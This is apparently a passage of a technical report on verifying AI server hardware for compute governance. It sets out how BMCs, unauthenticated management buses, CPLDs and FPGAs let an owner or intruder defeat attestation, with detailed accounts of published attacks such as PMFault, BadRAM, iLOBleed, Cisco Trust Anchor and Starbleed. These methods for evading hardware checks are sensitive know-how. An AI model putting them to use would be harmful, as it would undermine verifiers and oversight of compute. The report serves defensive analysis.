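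This argument is sound, but it only rules out forgery, and it assumes that the verifier has taken some precautions. The easiest is to choose the nonce. Another is not to treat the switch tray's NVUE route as an independent check. The BMC can generate the nonce on that route, so the evidence probably still passes through the BMC. If so, an inspector who compares the results from both routes is comparing two sets of evidence that the BMC has relayed.

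The BMC also controls which device receives a request. When the verifier requests attestations from both NVLink switches, the BMC could forward both nonces to the first switch's root of trust and return two valid signatures, leaving the second switch unchecked. If every root of trust has its own key, the verifier can detect this by comparing certificates, because both signatures would lead back to the same one. It also needs a record of which key belongs to which part. The BMC might even forward the request to a device in another machine, which a later section covers.

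Omission is harder to deal with, because a verifier with a fixed list of expected parts can detect that one is missing but not that there is an extra one. Suppose an owner has agreed to run a server with four network adapters and installs a fifth to connect it to a larger cluster. If the BMC leaves the fifth adapter off its list, all the expected parts still respond with valid signatures. This seldom matters in ordinary attestation, where the customer mostly wants to know that the promised parts are genuine. It matters for a limit on hardware, because an owner can break the limit just by adding a part that nobody declares.

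The argument does not apply to parts that cannot sign. The BMC has no evidence to collect from them, so the verifier has only the BMC's own statements about them.

### Statements that nobody signs

If the BMC's reports were reliable, a governance scheme could use the power readings and check the GPU serial numbers against the owner's declaration.

Encrypting the management traffic does not make these statements reliable. Arm advises the BMC and a device to set up an encrypted session when they exchange sensitive data, which stops an interposer on the bus from changing a reading on its way to the BMC. But the BMC decrypts the reading, and the session does not prevent it from then reporting a different number to the outside.

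The identity a management controller reports for a part can be editable data. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference talk by the security researcher HD Moore, lists commands on HPE's iLO 4 and iLO 5 controllers that permanently rewrite the identity of the server's memory modules. The firmware assigns these commands to the lowest level of access that an ordinary account receives, though Moore cautions that the device may enforce a different level.

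The other example is iLOBleed, a rootkit (malicious software that conceals itself) in iLO 4 firmware. The security company Amnpardaz documented it in 2021, and Moore dates its presence on servers to about 2020. It could wipe the server's disks on command. When an administrator upgraded the firmware, iLOBleed simulated the upgrade and remained in place. It could do this because the controller installs its own updates and reports its own version. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks would not have removed it either, because the controller has separate flash memory.

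A verifier can check some of the BMC's statements against another source. An inspector can check the power readings with their own electricity meter, and if a part includes its serial number in signed measurements, the verifier doesn't need the BMC's copy. It is much harder to find a second source for a power supply's firmware version or the number of adapters in a closed case.

### Control over the other parts

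The BMC can also change the machine it reports on, mainly by resetting parts and installing firmware. Under Arm's guidance, the BMC sends new firmware to GPUs, network adapters and storage devices over a management connection. It updates the power supplies and the host's start-up firmware by writing the new version directly into memory that it controls. A part that doesn't check firmware signatures will accept any firmware the BMC installs.

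Evidence describes a part only at the moment it is checked, and the BMC handles the request, so it can detect when the check is over. It could present approved firmware for the check and install another version afterwards. Changing the firmware usually means restarting the part, which would interrupt a training run. Frequent checks at unpredictable times would therefore make the swap disruptive, at least for GPUs and switches. A power supply or a small controller might restart without disturbing the work much.

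Some BMCs can access the server's memory. According to Moore, the iLO 4 controller can read and write it through a 16-megabyte window, without any software on the host and without the operating system being able to notice. In 2019 researchers used this window to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. If the BMC wrote to memory this way after start-up, the evidence that a TPM had recorded during start-up would not change. This access is harder on some newer controllers. *Lights Out*, Moore's slides for a second version of the talk, lists it as proven for iLO 4 but as work in progress for controllers from ASPEED, whose chips Supermicro uses in its BMCs.

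### A record of compromise

BMC firmware has a poor record of resisting attack. NVIDIA reports that its offensive security team examined a BMC firmware package common in data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

The most serious recent case involves MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to server manufacturers. In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2024-54085, that gives an attacker full administrative access without a password. An attacker can exploit it over the network or from the server's own operating system, and it received the maximum severity score of 10.0 (The Hacker News, 2025). Eclypsium found it while re-examining a similar flaw from 2023. AMI's patch for the earlier flaw had worked, but a new way around the login had appeared. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk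 In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* leaves open whether the patch or some other change caused it.

On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, with a remedy due by 16 July, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium warns that an intruder could alter firmware, damage hardware with excessive voltage or trap a server in a restart loop that its operator cannot stop.

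Several flaws in Supermicro's BMCs are more relevant to attestation because they defeat the check that is supposed to keep out unapproved firmware. The BMC installs an update only if the manufacturer's signature matches its contents. In January 2025, Supermicro disclosed one of these flaws, CVE-2024-10237, and credited Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's offensive security team with finding it. Altered firmware could still pass the check because the uploaded file itself specified which of its regions the signature covered.

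The repair took more than a year. Anton Ivanov of the security company Binarly bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw on another board. He describes these two flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, in *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025). He then bypassed the fixes for both, and Supermicro released more patches in January 2026. Ivanov concludes in *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) that these patches work, with two reservations. Supermicro still uses the same signing keys, and on one of the boards the new checks run inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control of that system could potentially bypass them.

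The table lists the four flaws from 2025. Their severity scores come from The Hacker News, Tenable's *CVE-2024-10237* (2025) and, for the two September flaws, a later report by The Hacker News (2025).

| Flaw | Confirmed on | Disclosed | Severity out of 10 | Access needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | Supermicro X12DPG-OA6 and X12STW-F | January 2025 | 7.2 | BMC administrator |
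| CVE-2024-54085 | HPE Cray XD670, Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U, one ASRockRack device | March 2025 | 10.0 | A connection to the BMC, no login |
| CVE-2025-7937 | Supermicro X12STW-F | September 2025 | 6.6 | BMC administrator |
| CVE-2025-6198 | Supermicro X13SEM-F | September 2025 | 6.4 | BMC administrator |

Eclypsium tested the HPE and Asus firmware while it was running, but only analysed the code for the ASRockRack device. CISA recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2025-6198 but rated its technical impact as total, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025).

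Research in 2026 suggests that these were not isolated cases. Much of it concerns the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), an older protocol for remote administration. A weakness in IPMI, public since 2013, lets anyone on the network obtain a hash of a BMC's password without logging in and then guess the password offline. In July, Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reported that the security company Lava had identified 36,872 BMCs on the public internet, of which 24,650 gave out such hashes. Moore's separate scan found a similar number, 24,129 of 40,634 IPMI devices.

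Factory passwords that look strong offer little protection. Supermicro's consist of ten capital letters, which gives about 141 trillion possibilities, and Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. Lava tested two exposed controllers at an American company that rents out GPU servers and recovered the factory password of each. The company fixed the problem after Lava reported it.

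In August, Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities across eight vendors. The work took about a month and used nine physical servers and 38 billion language-model tokens, most of which were earlier context that the models reread. Developing exploits used only six per cent of the tokens. A small company could do this work, and a state or an AI developer that wanted a vulnerability known only to itself certainly could.

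Before the latest flaws were found, roughly 12 per cent of BMCs on internal networks were open to an attacker who didn't need to crack a password, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. The new flaws raised the share to about one in three. Moore, whose company is runZero, drew these data from a sample of company networks, and an AI data centre may isolate its controllers better. But some of the flaws are in OpenBMC, which is also in NVIDIA's BlueField adapters and Supermicro's newest servers, so one mistake can affect several manufacturers at once. In September, runZero's post *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let attackers bypass the login and raise their privileges.

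### Measuring the BMC from outside

Manufacturers' answer to this record is to have a separate chip measure the BMC's firmware, as an external root of trust does in the GB200 switch tray. The BMC still carries this evidence to the verifier but cannot alter it, and if the BMC withheld it, the verifier would be missing a response it expects. A rootkit that changed the firmware image, as iLOBleed did, could fake a version number but not a signed hash.

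How much the hash proves depends on how much of the firmware it covers. The Supermicro X13SEM-F has a root-of-trust feature that authenticates firmware when the BMC starts, but Ivanov found that it checks only the bootloader. He installed an altered operating system kernel, and it ran. According to NVIDIA, its external root attests the BMC image, which appears to be broader coverage. A verifier should ask the manufacturer exactly which regions are covered, since "root of trust" on a data sheet could describe either arrangement.

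Measuring the complete image would still miss an attack on approved firmware. Someone who used CVE-2024-54085 to log in would be controlling software with the correct hash. Once a flaw became public, the verifier could stop accepting the affected firmware version, which a signed hash reliably identifies. However, every machine running that version would then fail verification until its owner installed a repaired one. In the Supermicro case, the verifier would have had to reject affected boards for about a year or accept firmware known to be vulnerable.

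A hash of the BMC's flash also does not reveal changes in its working memory, where an attacker's code can run until the next restart without altering the stored image. Arm suggests that a platform's root of trust could check the stored firmware periodically as well as at start-up. This would detect an unauthorised write to the flash, but not code that exists only in memory.

A BMC stores its accounts, network addresses and other settings separately from the firmware image, because administrators need to change them. These settings differ on every machine, so no manufacturer can publish one correct hash for them. Moore's second set of slides includes a way to run code on a BMC by restoring an altered configuration backup. A measurement of the image alone may not reveal this, so the verifier would also need a measurement of the configuration and a policy on which settings to allow.

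### An owner needs no exploit

Most of this research assumes that the attacker is an intruder, but the owner of a governed system already has the administrator password. A verifier should therefore read the severity scores differently. CVE-2024-10237 scores 7.2, where the same formula would give 9.8 if no privileges were needed, because the attacker must have high privileges, which the owner already has.

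Much of what an owner might want to do doesn't require a flaw. The owner can use the BMC's normal functions to disconnect a part before an inspection, load an older signed release, or reset a device once the verifier has finished. According to Moore, OpenBMC accepts commands from the server's own operating system over an internal channel, with administrator rights and no password. Someone who controls the host can therefore gain control of the BMC, unless the manufacturer or owner has restricted that channel.

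The owner may not even need to tamper with the BMC. A verifier reaches the BMC's web interface over the owner's network, so the owner could place another computer between them that passes the signed evidence through unchanged but rewrites the unsigned inventory. The web server's certificate would normally expose this interception, but OpenBMC lets administrators install or replace that certificate, and Sun's design keeps it separate from the devices' own certificates. The owner could therefore give the intermediate computer a certificate that the verifier has been told to expect. The sample commands in NVIDIA's BlueField manual skip the certificate check, which is common in examples but would make the substitution even easier.

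The BMC's external root could then correctly attest to approved firmware while the verifier read an inventory that the BMC never produced. To prevent this, the BMC would have to sign its inventory together with the verifier's nonce, using a key that only approved firmware can obtain. DICE already derives such keys for other purposes. The signature would prove which firmware compiled the inventory, but the inventory could still be wrong, because the BMC gets its information about most parts by querying them over management buses, where it often cannot verify which device is responding.

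## Management buses that do not authenticate the sender

Inside a server, the BMC reaches most other parts over pairs of wires that several chips share. A command on these wires includes the address of its target but no proof of which part sent it. Replies also lack this proof, so another chip on the wires could have sent them. Even a BMC with sound firmware can therefore pass false data to a verifier, and a part can act on a command that the BMC never sent.

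### Two wires and an address

I2C, the oldest of these buses, has one wire for data and one for a clock signal that synchronizes the chips. A controller starts each exchange and a target responds. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) describes the message format. The controller first sends the target's seven-bit address and one bit that marks the message as a read or a write. The target acknowledges by pulling the data wire low for one clock cycle. The controller then sends the number of the register it wants, and the data follows in groups of eight bits, with an acknowledgement after each group.

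This format has no field identifying the sender. Any chip on the bus can pull the wires low, so any chip with the right circuitry can issue commands, and the target handles all their commands the same way. The acknowledgement shows only that something responded to the address, not which device it was.

A seven-bit I2C address has 128 possible values, some of them reserved, and manufacturers fix the address of many parts. Eight identical cards on one bus would all respond to the same address at once. Board designers avoid this with a multiplexer, a switch that connects the controller to one branch of the bus at a time. The BMC's record of which card it read then depends on the multiplexer's setting, which the BMC usually changes with another I2C message.

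The System Management Bus (SMBus) is a stricter version of I2C with time limits, standard message formats and an optional check byte. The sender calculates the check byte from the message with a public formula, so it can reveal errors caused by electrical noise but not a forged message. The Power Management Bus (PMBus) adds commands for power supplies and voltage regulators, such as setting an output voltage, reading a temperature or switching the output off. Manufacturers can add their own commands.

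I3C is a faster successor to I2C that can share wires with many I2C parts. When the bus starts, each device sends a 48-bit identifier that includes a manufacturer number, and the controller then assigns it an address. Identical parts no longer collide as long as their identifiers differ. Devices can also join a bus that is already running, and they can send in-band interrupts over the same two wires instead of using a separate one. An interrupt includes the address of the device that raised it, but another chip could send that address or the 48-bit identifier, and I3C itself doesn't require a key to authenticate either. Arm recommends making the BMC the primary controller on I3C management connections, but this doesn't let a device check who sent a command.

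### What travels over MCTP

MCTP adds a common message format on top of these buses, so a BMC can use the same messages over I2C, I3C or PCIe. It gives every endpoint an eight-bit number. Each packet contains the numbers of its source and destination, and the sender fills in the source number itself.

*OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues), a set of interface requirements for accelerators, has the main BMC assign all the numbers. If the BMC finds a bridge, a device that connects two or more MCTP buses, it gives the bridge a block of numbers to distribute to the devices behind it. The BMC therefore depends on the bridge to learn which devices are there. A bridge that reports falsely could leave out a device or add one that doesn't exist.

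Most of the traffic uses the Platform Level Data Model (PLDM), which covers sensor readings, settings and firmware updates. Blocker and colleagues require accelerator cards to accept a power limit and a reset through PLDM. PLDM also has records that directly describe what a card contains, such as two GPUs, the link between them and a PCIe controller. PLDM does not sign these records.

SPDM messages travel over the same transport but can include signatures. A GPU could therefore provide signed evidence of its firmware and then let any chip that can reach it lower its power limit with an unsigned command.

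### Authority from wiring and authority from a key

A voltage regulator changes its output when it receives a valid command, without checking which chip sent it. The board's designer assumed that only suitable parts would be connected to the bus, so any connected chip has the authority to send commands. If the regulator required authentication, the sender would have to prove that it holds a secret key, and a chip without the key could not command the regulator just by being connected.

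Trusting a sender because of its position on the bus works reasonably well against strangers, because the owner can keep them away from the wires, but it does not protect against the owner. The table lists what a bus message can typically do and how an owner might misuse it.

| Message | Typical recipient | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Read or write identity data | EEPROM, a small rewritable memory chip | Give a card another serial number, or a memory module another size |
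| Set a voltage | Voltage regulator | Cause calculation errors in a processor, or destroy it |
| Reset | GPU, network adapter or small controller | Restart a part with different firmware after a check |
| Change a multiplexer's setting | Multiplexer | Make the BMC read one card in place of another |
| Start a firmware update | Any part with replaceable firmware | Install an older signed release, or altered firmware if the part doesn't check signatures |

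An owner or intruder can send such messages through the BMC, but other parts can send them too. Chen and Oswald found that a PCIe card plugged into a server could connect to the motherboard's I2C bus, so a compromised graphics card might send commands to the regulators. On their main test board, a jumper (a small removable connector) disabled this connection by default, but on other designs the connection may be permanent.

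### PMFault

The main test board was a Supermicro X11SSL-CF with an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6 processor and an ASPEED BMC. The processor requests its voltage from the regulator over a private link, but a command sent to the regulator over PMBus can override that request. Supermicro shipped the board with PMBus connected to the general SMBus. Two jumpers could separate the buses, but the manual didn't mention them.

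The attacker in Chen and Oswald's paper controlled the server's operating system but had no BMC password and no physical access to the machine. The attack worked because the BMC forwarded bus messages for the host without requiring a login. The BMC also accepted altered firmware over the same internal channel, but the attacker didn't need to alter it. The forwarding function worked as intended, and the danger came from the device that received the messages.

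In the first experiment, Chen and Oswald lowered the processor's voltage while it computed a digital signature inside an SGX enclave, a protected area that even the operating system should not be able to read. A processor with too little voltage makes mistakes, and one wrong signature of this type can reveal the private key. They ran 253 tests in 545 minutes. Of these, 194 produced faults, and 66 of the faulty results revealed the key, about one every eight minutes.

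The second experiment raised the regulator's output to about 2.84 volts for roughly a millisecond, above the 1.52-volt maximum that Intel specifies for this processor. Two such pulses destroyed the processor within seconds. Chen and Oswald repeated the result on a second, identical processor and then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

Intel had already blocked an earlier method of lowering the voltage from software, and SGX attestation lets an outsider confirm that the block is active. PMFault bypassed the block because its command reached the regulator by another route. SGX attestation covers neither the BMC's firmware nor the board's jumpers, so the evidence an outsider received would still have been valid while an attacker controlled the processor's voltage.

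The extent of the problem is less certain. Chen and Oswald crashed two other Supermicro boards of the same generation by lowering the voltage, and believe that the whole generation is affected. On an ASRock board, they could switch off the processor's power, and only someone at the machine could restore it. The attack failed on the next-generation Supermicro model they tested, where the BMC checked firmware signatures and filtered bus messages, and the processor had no connection to the regulators' PMBus. These were all CPU boards, so the results don't show that the regulators on a current GPU board are exposed.

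An owner has little reason to destroy its own processors but could benefit greatly from extracting a key from one. Chen and Oswald cite 2021 work in which Buhren and colleagues used voltage faults against AMD's security processor to obtain the secrets behind its attestation. A voltage regulator can therefore endanger the keys of the chip it powers, even if it holds none itself. The attack required physical access, which the owner of a governed system has, and an owner with those secrets could sign false evidence.

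### BadRAM

Every plug-in server memory module has a small EEPROM called the serial presence detect (SPD) chip, which stores the module's size, speed, serial number and date of manufacture. The start-up firmware reads this chip over SMBus, or over an I3C-based bus for newer DDR5 modules, and uses the data, which nothing authenticates, to set up the processor's memory controller.

*Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) includes the paper that introduced BadRAM, an attack that Wilke, Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in December 2024. They changed the SPD chip on a memory module so that the module reported twice its real size. If a 16-gigabyte module reports 32 gigabytes, the processor uses one more address bit than the module has. The module ignores the extra bit, so two addresses that the processor treats as separate lead to the same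 memory cell. Wilke calls such a pair aliases.

The target was AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company that runs it. SEV-SNP encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page. Before the host software writes to a page, the processor checks the table and blocks the write if the page belongs to a protected virtual machine. But the table lists pages by address, and the alias of a protected page has a different address, so the host could write to protected memory through the alias. It could also alter the table itself, which AMD had left unencrypted.

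On a server with an AMD EPYC 7313P and one altered module, the researchers used this access to defeat attestation. When a virtual machine starts, AMD's security processor hashes its initial contents and stores the hash in encrypted memory. The researchers recorded the encrypted hash of an unmodified virtual machine, started a version with a backdoor, and used an alias to replace the new encrypted hash with the recorded one. The security processor then signed a report describing the unmodified version. A customer who relied on that report would have sent the key to an encrypted disk, and the backdoor would have passed it to the host.

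The equipment for BadRAM cost about $10, and the attack requires access to a memory module only once. An earlier hardware attack that observed memory traffic needed a $170,000 interposer and continuous access to the machine. Most modules the researchers examined had write protection on the SPD chip, but the industry standard requires that someone with physical access be able to remove that protection. The Record's *BadRAM* notes that an attacker at a large cloud company would need to reach the chip itself. This is an obstacle for an intruder but not for the owner, who buys and installs the modules.

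Intel's newer protections withstood the attack because they check for aliases at start-up. With altered modules installed, one test server failed to start once the aliases fell inside protected memory, and another started but refused to create protected virtual machines. Intel's original SGX has no such check. Its stronger encryption prevented changes to the data, but the researchers could still see where in memory an enclave was writing.

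### AMD's fix and its limits

AMD adopted a similar check. Its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware updates for third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. The updated firmware searches for aliases and sets a flag in the attestation report if it has completed the search since the last reset and found none. AMD also advises customers to use modules that lock the SPD chip and to follow good physical security practices.

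Before the update, the signed report depended on an unsigned number from the memory module but did not disclose this. Now the processor tests the memory itself and records the result in the report as a flag that a verifier can check. The verifier has to require this flag because an owner who leaves the old firmware in place will still produce a report with a valid signature.

A start-up check cannot detect a change that comes later. Wilke warned that special hardware could hide aliases until the check had finished. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere presented Battering RAM, which creates aliases while the machine is running, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). KU Leuven (2025) says that an attacker who can reach the motherboard can carry it out without leaving a trace. Manufacturers don't promise to stop attacks of this type. When other researchers read protected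 data with an interposer on DDR5 memory, AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. That may be acceptable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards, but it leaves a governance verifier without protection against the most likely attacker.

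Physical access isn't always necessary either. In *Download More RAM*, Collins, Chothia and colleagues (2026) created aliases on Windows computers with software alone. According to the University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026), Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA each sell at least one line of consumer memory whose SPD chip has no write protection. Collins and colleagues say Microsoft's patch is only a partial fix. Servers generally use other modules, so the result is weak evidence about AI data centres, but it shows how much security depends on write protection that the manufacturer may have left off.

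### A false description under a genuine signature

BadRAM is the clearest published case of a part that misreports a machine's composition. The attack needed only one wrong number in a chip that cannot prove its data is correct. It did not require replacing the processor, stealing a key or altering any firmware in the memory module. The start-up firmware read the number correctly, the processor arranged its memory accordingly, and the false description affected evidence with a genuine AMD signature. A verifier who checked the processor and its firmware version would have found nothing wrong.

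Blocker and colleagues require each accelerator card to carry an identity EEPROM of at least 512 bytes that contains the card's manufacturer, product name, part number and serial number. Boards with several GPUs need one too. The BMC reads this chip before attestation begins. The chip's standard data format has checksums but no signature, so an inventory built from these chips could list a card as a less powerful model, or list an undeclared card under the serial number of a declared one.

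AMD's approach cannot verify identifiers such as serial numbers. A processor can test how much memory it has by writing to one address and reading from another, but no comparable test shows whether a serial number is true. The verifier can instead use the identity in a chip's certificate, but only for parts that have one, such as GPUs. If the certificate and the EEPROM disagree, the verifier can treat that as a reason to inspect the card.

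### Encrypted sessions over MCTP

The standard remedy for unauthenticated commands is SPDM secured messages over MCTP. After the key exchange described in the first section, the BMC and the device share session keys. The sender encrypts each message and adds an authentication tag, a short code that only someone with the keys can calculate. Both sides also count messages so that the receiver can reject one that arrives twice. A PLDM command can travel inside such a message, which gives a power limit or a reset the same protection as attestation traffic. The MCTP addresses stay readable so that bridges can forward the packets. An interposer can still drop or delay a message, but the receiver will detect any change to it.

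For a session to protect commands, the BMC must also prove its identity to the GPU, and the GPU must reject the same commands outside the session. By default, SPDM authenticates only the device that responds. The BMC can therefore verify which GPU it is communicating with, but the GPU can verify only that the same unknown party is still at the other end. SPDM can also authenticate the BMC, but this is optional. If the GPU accepts the same commands outside the session, an attacker can send them unencrypted. Even when both conditions are met, a session does not protect against commands that the owner sends through the BMC.

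There is little public evidence that accelerators use these sessions on their management buses. Blocker and colleagues require an accelerator to support SPDM certificates, the challenge and signed measurements. The measurements must be fresh every time, which is stricter than SPDM itself. The requirements don't include key exchange or encryption, so an accelerator can meet them without opening a session.

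NVIDIA cites DSP0275, the standard for carrying ordinary SPDM messages over MCTP, for its network products and external roots of trust that support SPDM. NVIDIA's entry does not mention DSP0276, the separate standard for secured messages. This is consistent with the 2025 command list described earlier, in which NVIDIA's network devices support no key exchange. The entry covers network products, so it does not show what NVIDIA's GPUs can do.

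Arm's server requirements for BMCs include SPDM over MCTP from level M3 upwards, and Arm also provides guidance on mutual attestation and encryption. But a compliance level doesn't prove that a particular BMC opens an SPDM session with each device, or that the device would refuse an unencrypted command. Until a manufacturer demonstrates both for a specific server, a verifier should assume that other chips on the bus can forge management commands.

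### Parts that will never have a key

Secured messages need a processor and a key at both ends, and an identity EEPROM has neither. The manufacturer could sign the EEPROM's contents, which would stop an owner from inventing a serial number. But the owner could copy the signed contents to another card, where the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the card needs a chip that can answer a fresh challenge, and that chip would then replace the EEPROM as proof of identity.

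Locking the EEPROM permanently at the factory would help a little. An owner could still replace a locked chip, but doing so on thousands of modules would take far more work than rewriting unlocked chips. Older DDR3 memory allowed permanent locks on SPD chips, but DDR4 and DDR5 require a lock that can be undone.

Voltage regulators also accept commands without authenticating the sender. The one on the X11SSL-CF could restrict its settings with a 16-bit passcode, but Chen and Oswald dismiss this because an attacker could try all 65,536 values. They recommend regulators with a voltage limit built into the hardware, or a small chip that blocks dangerous commands on the bus. The built-in limit protects better against the server's owner, who could disconnect the chip but would have to replace the regulator to remove the limit. Neither would necessarily stop faults caused by low voltage, because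 a voltage that is normal at a low clock speed can make a processor fail at a higher one.

For that reason, Chen and Oswald want the long-term defence against faults to be inside the processor package, either as sensors that monitor the supply voltage or as a built-in regulator. The processor could then detect a bad supply no matter who sent the command, and the external regulator would not need a key. Intel has already presented voltage monitoring of this kind for critical parts of its systems.

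## CPLDs, FPGAs and small controllers

Some of the most important signals in a server run on single wires that hold a processor in reset, switch on a voltage or connect a flash chip. A CPLD or small FPGA usually drives them. These signals never travel over a management bus, and they carry no address or signature.

### What programmable logic does on a board

A processor or GPU needs several supply voltages, and switching them on in the wrong order can damage it. The programmable logic switches on one voltage regulator, waits until its output is stable and then switches on the next. A large board can need many of these steps. Intel has described a sequencer that handles up to 144 voltages and fits in one of its small FPGAs or CPLDs.

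Once the voltages are stable, the logic releases the reset signals and the chips start. A chip held in reset runs nothing, so the part that drives this signal controls when the chip starts and can restart it at any time. As a chip leaves reset, it reads the voltage on certain pins, called configuration straps, to select options such as where to load firmware from. Resistors fix some straps permanently, but programmable logic can drive others and change them between starts.

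Many boards also keep a second copy of a processor's firmware on another flash chip in case the first copy is damaged. Programmable logic can choose which chip the processor reads. *Platform Firmware Resiliency*, a guide to protecting start-up firmware, counts such logic among the device firmware that may matter when verifying the rest of the system. Boards differ in which of these jobs the CPLD does, and an inventory entry doesn't show which wires it controls.

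### Measuring a circuit

Firmware is a list of instructions that a processor carries out, whereas a configuration bitstream is a file of settings that turns the blank logic of an FPGA or CPLD into a particular circuit. A blank FPGA has no code that could measure this file as it loads, so either a fixed block built into the device has to measure it, or another chip has to read it from storage to measure it.

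The most common FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload it from a separate flash chip, as Ender, Moradi and Paar explain in *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2020). An external root of trust can read that flash chip and hash the bitstream. Most CPLDs and some small FPGAs store their configuration in on-chip memory. An outside chip could read it only through the device's programming interface, which manufacturers often lock to prevent copying, so these parts need their own root of trust.

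A hash of external flash also leaves some uncertainty about what the FPGA is running. Xilinx FPGAs can accept a bitstream through several interfaces, so the flash could hold the approved file while the FPGA runs a circuit loaded another way. An inspector could settle the question by reading the configuration back from the FPGA. However, Ender and colleagues note that 7-Series chips block readback on all external ports when bitstream encryption, which protects the design against copying, is on.

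A verifier can't easily work out what an unfamiliar bitstream does. Tools that recover a circuit from its bitstream are slow and often work for only one manufacturer, according to *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026). The paper proposes a faster check that calculates statistics on the file's bytes as the file loads. This could flag a suspicious file but wouldn't show what the circuit does, so a verifier still needs a reference hash from the board's manufacturer. The verifier also needs to know that the FPGA is genuine, which *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (2026) treats as separate from checking that the bitstream is authentic.

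### Is such a simple part harmless?

The CPLD's wires control parts that can do much more than it can. There is a reasonable case for ignoring the CPLD, since it has far too little logic to run an AI model, training data doesn't pass through it, and if it fails, the server probably won't start. But this case considers only what the CPLD can do by itself.

An external root of trust provides accurate evidence about a BMC only if the BMC loads the firmware that the root hashed. An altered CPLD that controls the connection to the flash could let the root read approved firmware and then connect the BMC to a different chip. The root would sign the correct hash and the verifier's fresh nonce, while the BMC ran other firmware.

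The attack is harder if the root checks both of a component's flash memories, as in the GB200 switch tray, because the owner then gains nothing by switching between them. The owner would have to add a third chip or rewrite one of the two memories after the check. Adding a chip requires soldering on every machine, which may be practical for ten servers but much less so for ten thousand.

How much the root can detect depends on the wiring. If the BMC can reach its flash only through the root, and the root drives the BMC's reset directly, an altered CPLD can do little more than cut the power. If the reset signal passes through the CPLD, an altered CPLD could let the BMC start before the check has finished. A root that monitors the flash might detect an early read, but it would not detect a read from a chip it isn't connected to.

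A GPU with an internal root of trust hashes the firmware it loads, so switching it to a second flash chip would change its attestation evidence. The manufacturer can also have the root measure the configuration straps. A component that only checks signatures might still load an older signed release from the second chip.

These scenarios follow from how the parts connect, and no one seems to have published a demonstration on an AI server. An owner might be able to alter the CPLD without opening the case. On the DGX H100, an administrator updates the motherboard's CPLD through the BMC, and the sample update in NVIDIA's *Updating the CPLDs on the Motherboard Tray* took eight seconds, not counting a separate activation step. If the CPLD accepts only signed files, the owner can still buy the same model of chip, program it and solder it in place of the original. A verifier could detect that replacement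 only if the original chip had a key.

### Cisco's Trust Anchor

The closest published case comes from network equipment. In 2013 Cisco introduced the Trust Anchor module, a security component that checks a device's firmware at startup. *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (Kataria, Housley and colleagues, 2019) examined the version in the ASR 1001-X router, where an FPGA did this job. The FPGA loaded its bitstream from external flash, gave the main processor its first boot code and checked the bootloader. If the check failed, the FPGA reset the processor after about 100 seconds.

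Nothing checked the FPGA itself. It could not authenticate its own bitstream, and the router's update software accepted any file. The researchers didn't have to understand the whole circuit, because the FPGA controls the rest of the router through a few hundred pins at most. Changing 15 bytes removed the FPGA's ability to reset the processor, so the router would keep running an altered bootloader. That bootloader could hide the warning about the failed check. The 15-byte change also blocked further bitstream updates, so an ordinary update could no longer repair the FPGA.

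An attacker needs administrator access to the router's operating system. Kataria and colleagues gained this access through a second flaw, which let them run the whole attack remotely. Cisco (2019) listed more than a hundred products affected by the Trust Anchor flaw (CVE-2019-1649) but knew of no malicious use. It added that an attack built for one hardware platform was unlikely to work on another. These obstacles matter less in an AI cluster, where thousands of servers may be identical and the owner already has administrator access.

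Most of Cisco's fixes required reprogramming a low-level component on site, and a failed attempt could leave the device unusable. Kataria and colleagues consider these fixes a first step, because a proper remedy requires new hardware. They recommend a root of trust that nobody can change, attestation that continues while the device is running, and a design in which no FPGA pin controls the processor's reset.

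### Starbleed and what newer chips changed

An obvious remedy is an FPGA that rejects unapproved bitstreams, but Ender, Moradi and Paar broke this protection on Xilinx 7-Series FPGAs with the Starbleed attack. Xilinx, now part of AMD, offered bitstream encryption on these chips, which was meant to ensure that only someone with the secret key could produce a file the chip would accept. The researchers made the chip decrypt its own bitstream and reveal the contents piece by piece, which took 3 hours and 42 minutes on one Kintex-7 model. They could also produce altered bitstreams that the chip accepted as genuine.

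The attack needs only access to a configuration interface, not expensive equipment. It could work remotely if the FPGA gets its bitstream from a network-connected microcontroller. The chip had two design mistakes. It acted on commands in the bitstream before checking that the bitstream was authentic, and the key for that check was inside the encrypted bitstream, so anyone who broke the encryption could also forge a bitstream that passed the check.

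Xilinx confirmed the flaw in September 2019, a day after receiving the report, and said it could not be patched without changing the silicon. The 7-Series then brought in around 35 per cent of Xilinx's revenue, and FPGAs can stay in service for decades. National Instruments said in *Starbleed* that none of its products used the vulnerable feature. A verifier should read such statements carefully, because a product that doesn't use bitstream encryption may have no protection for its bitstream.

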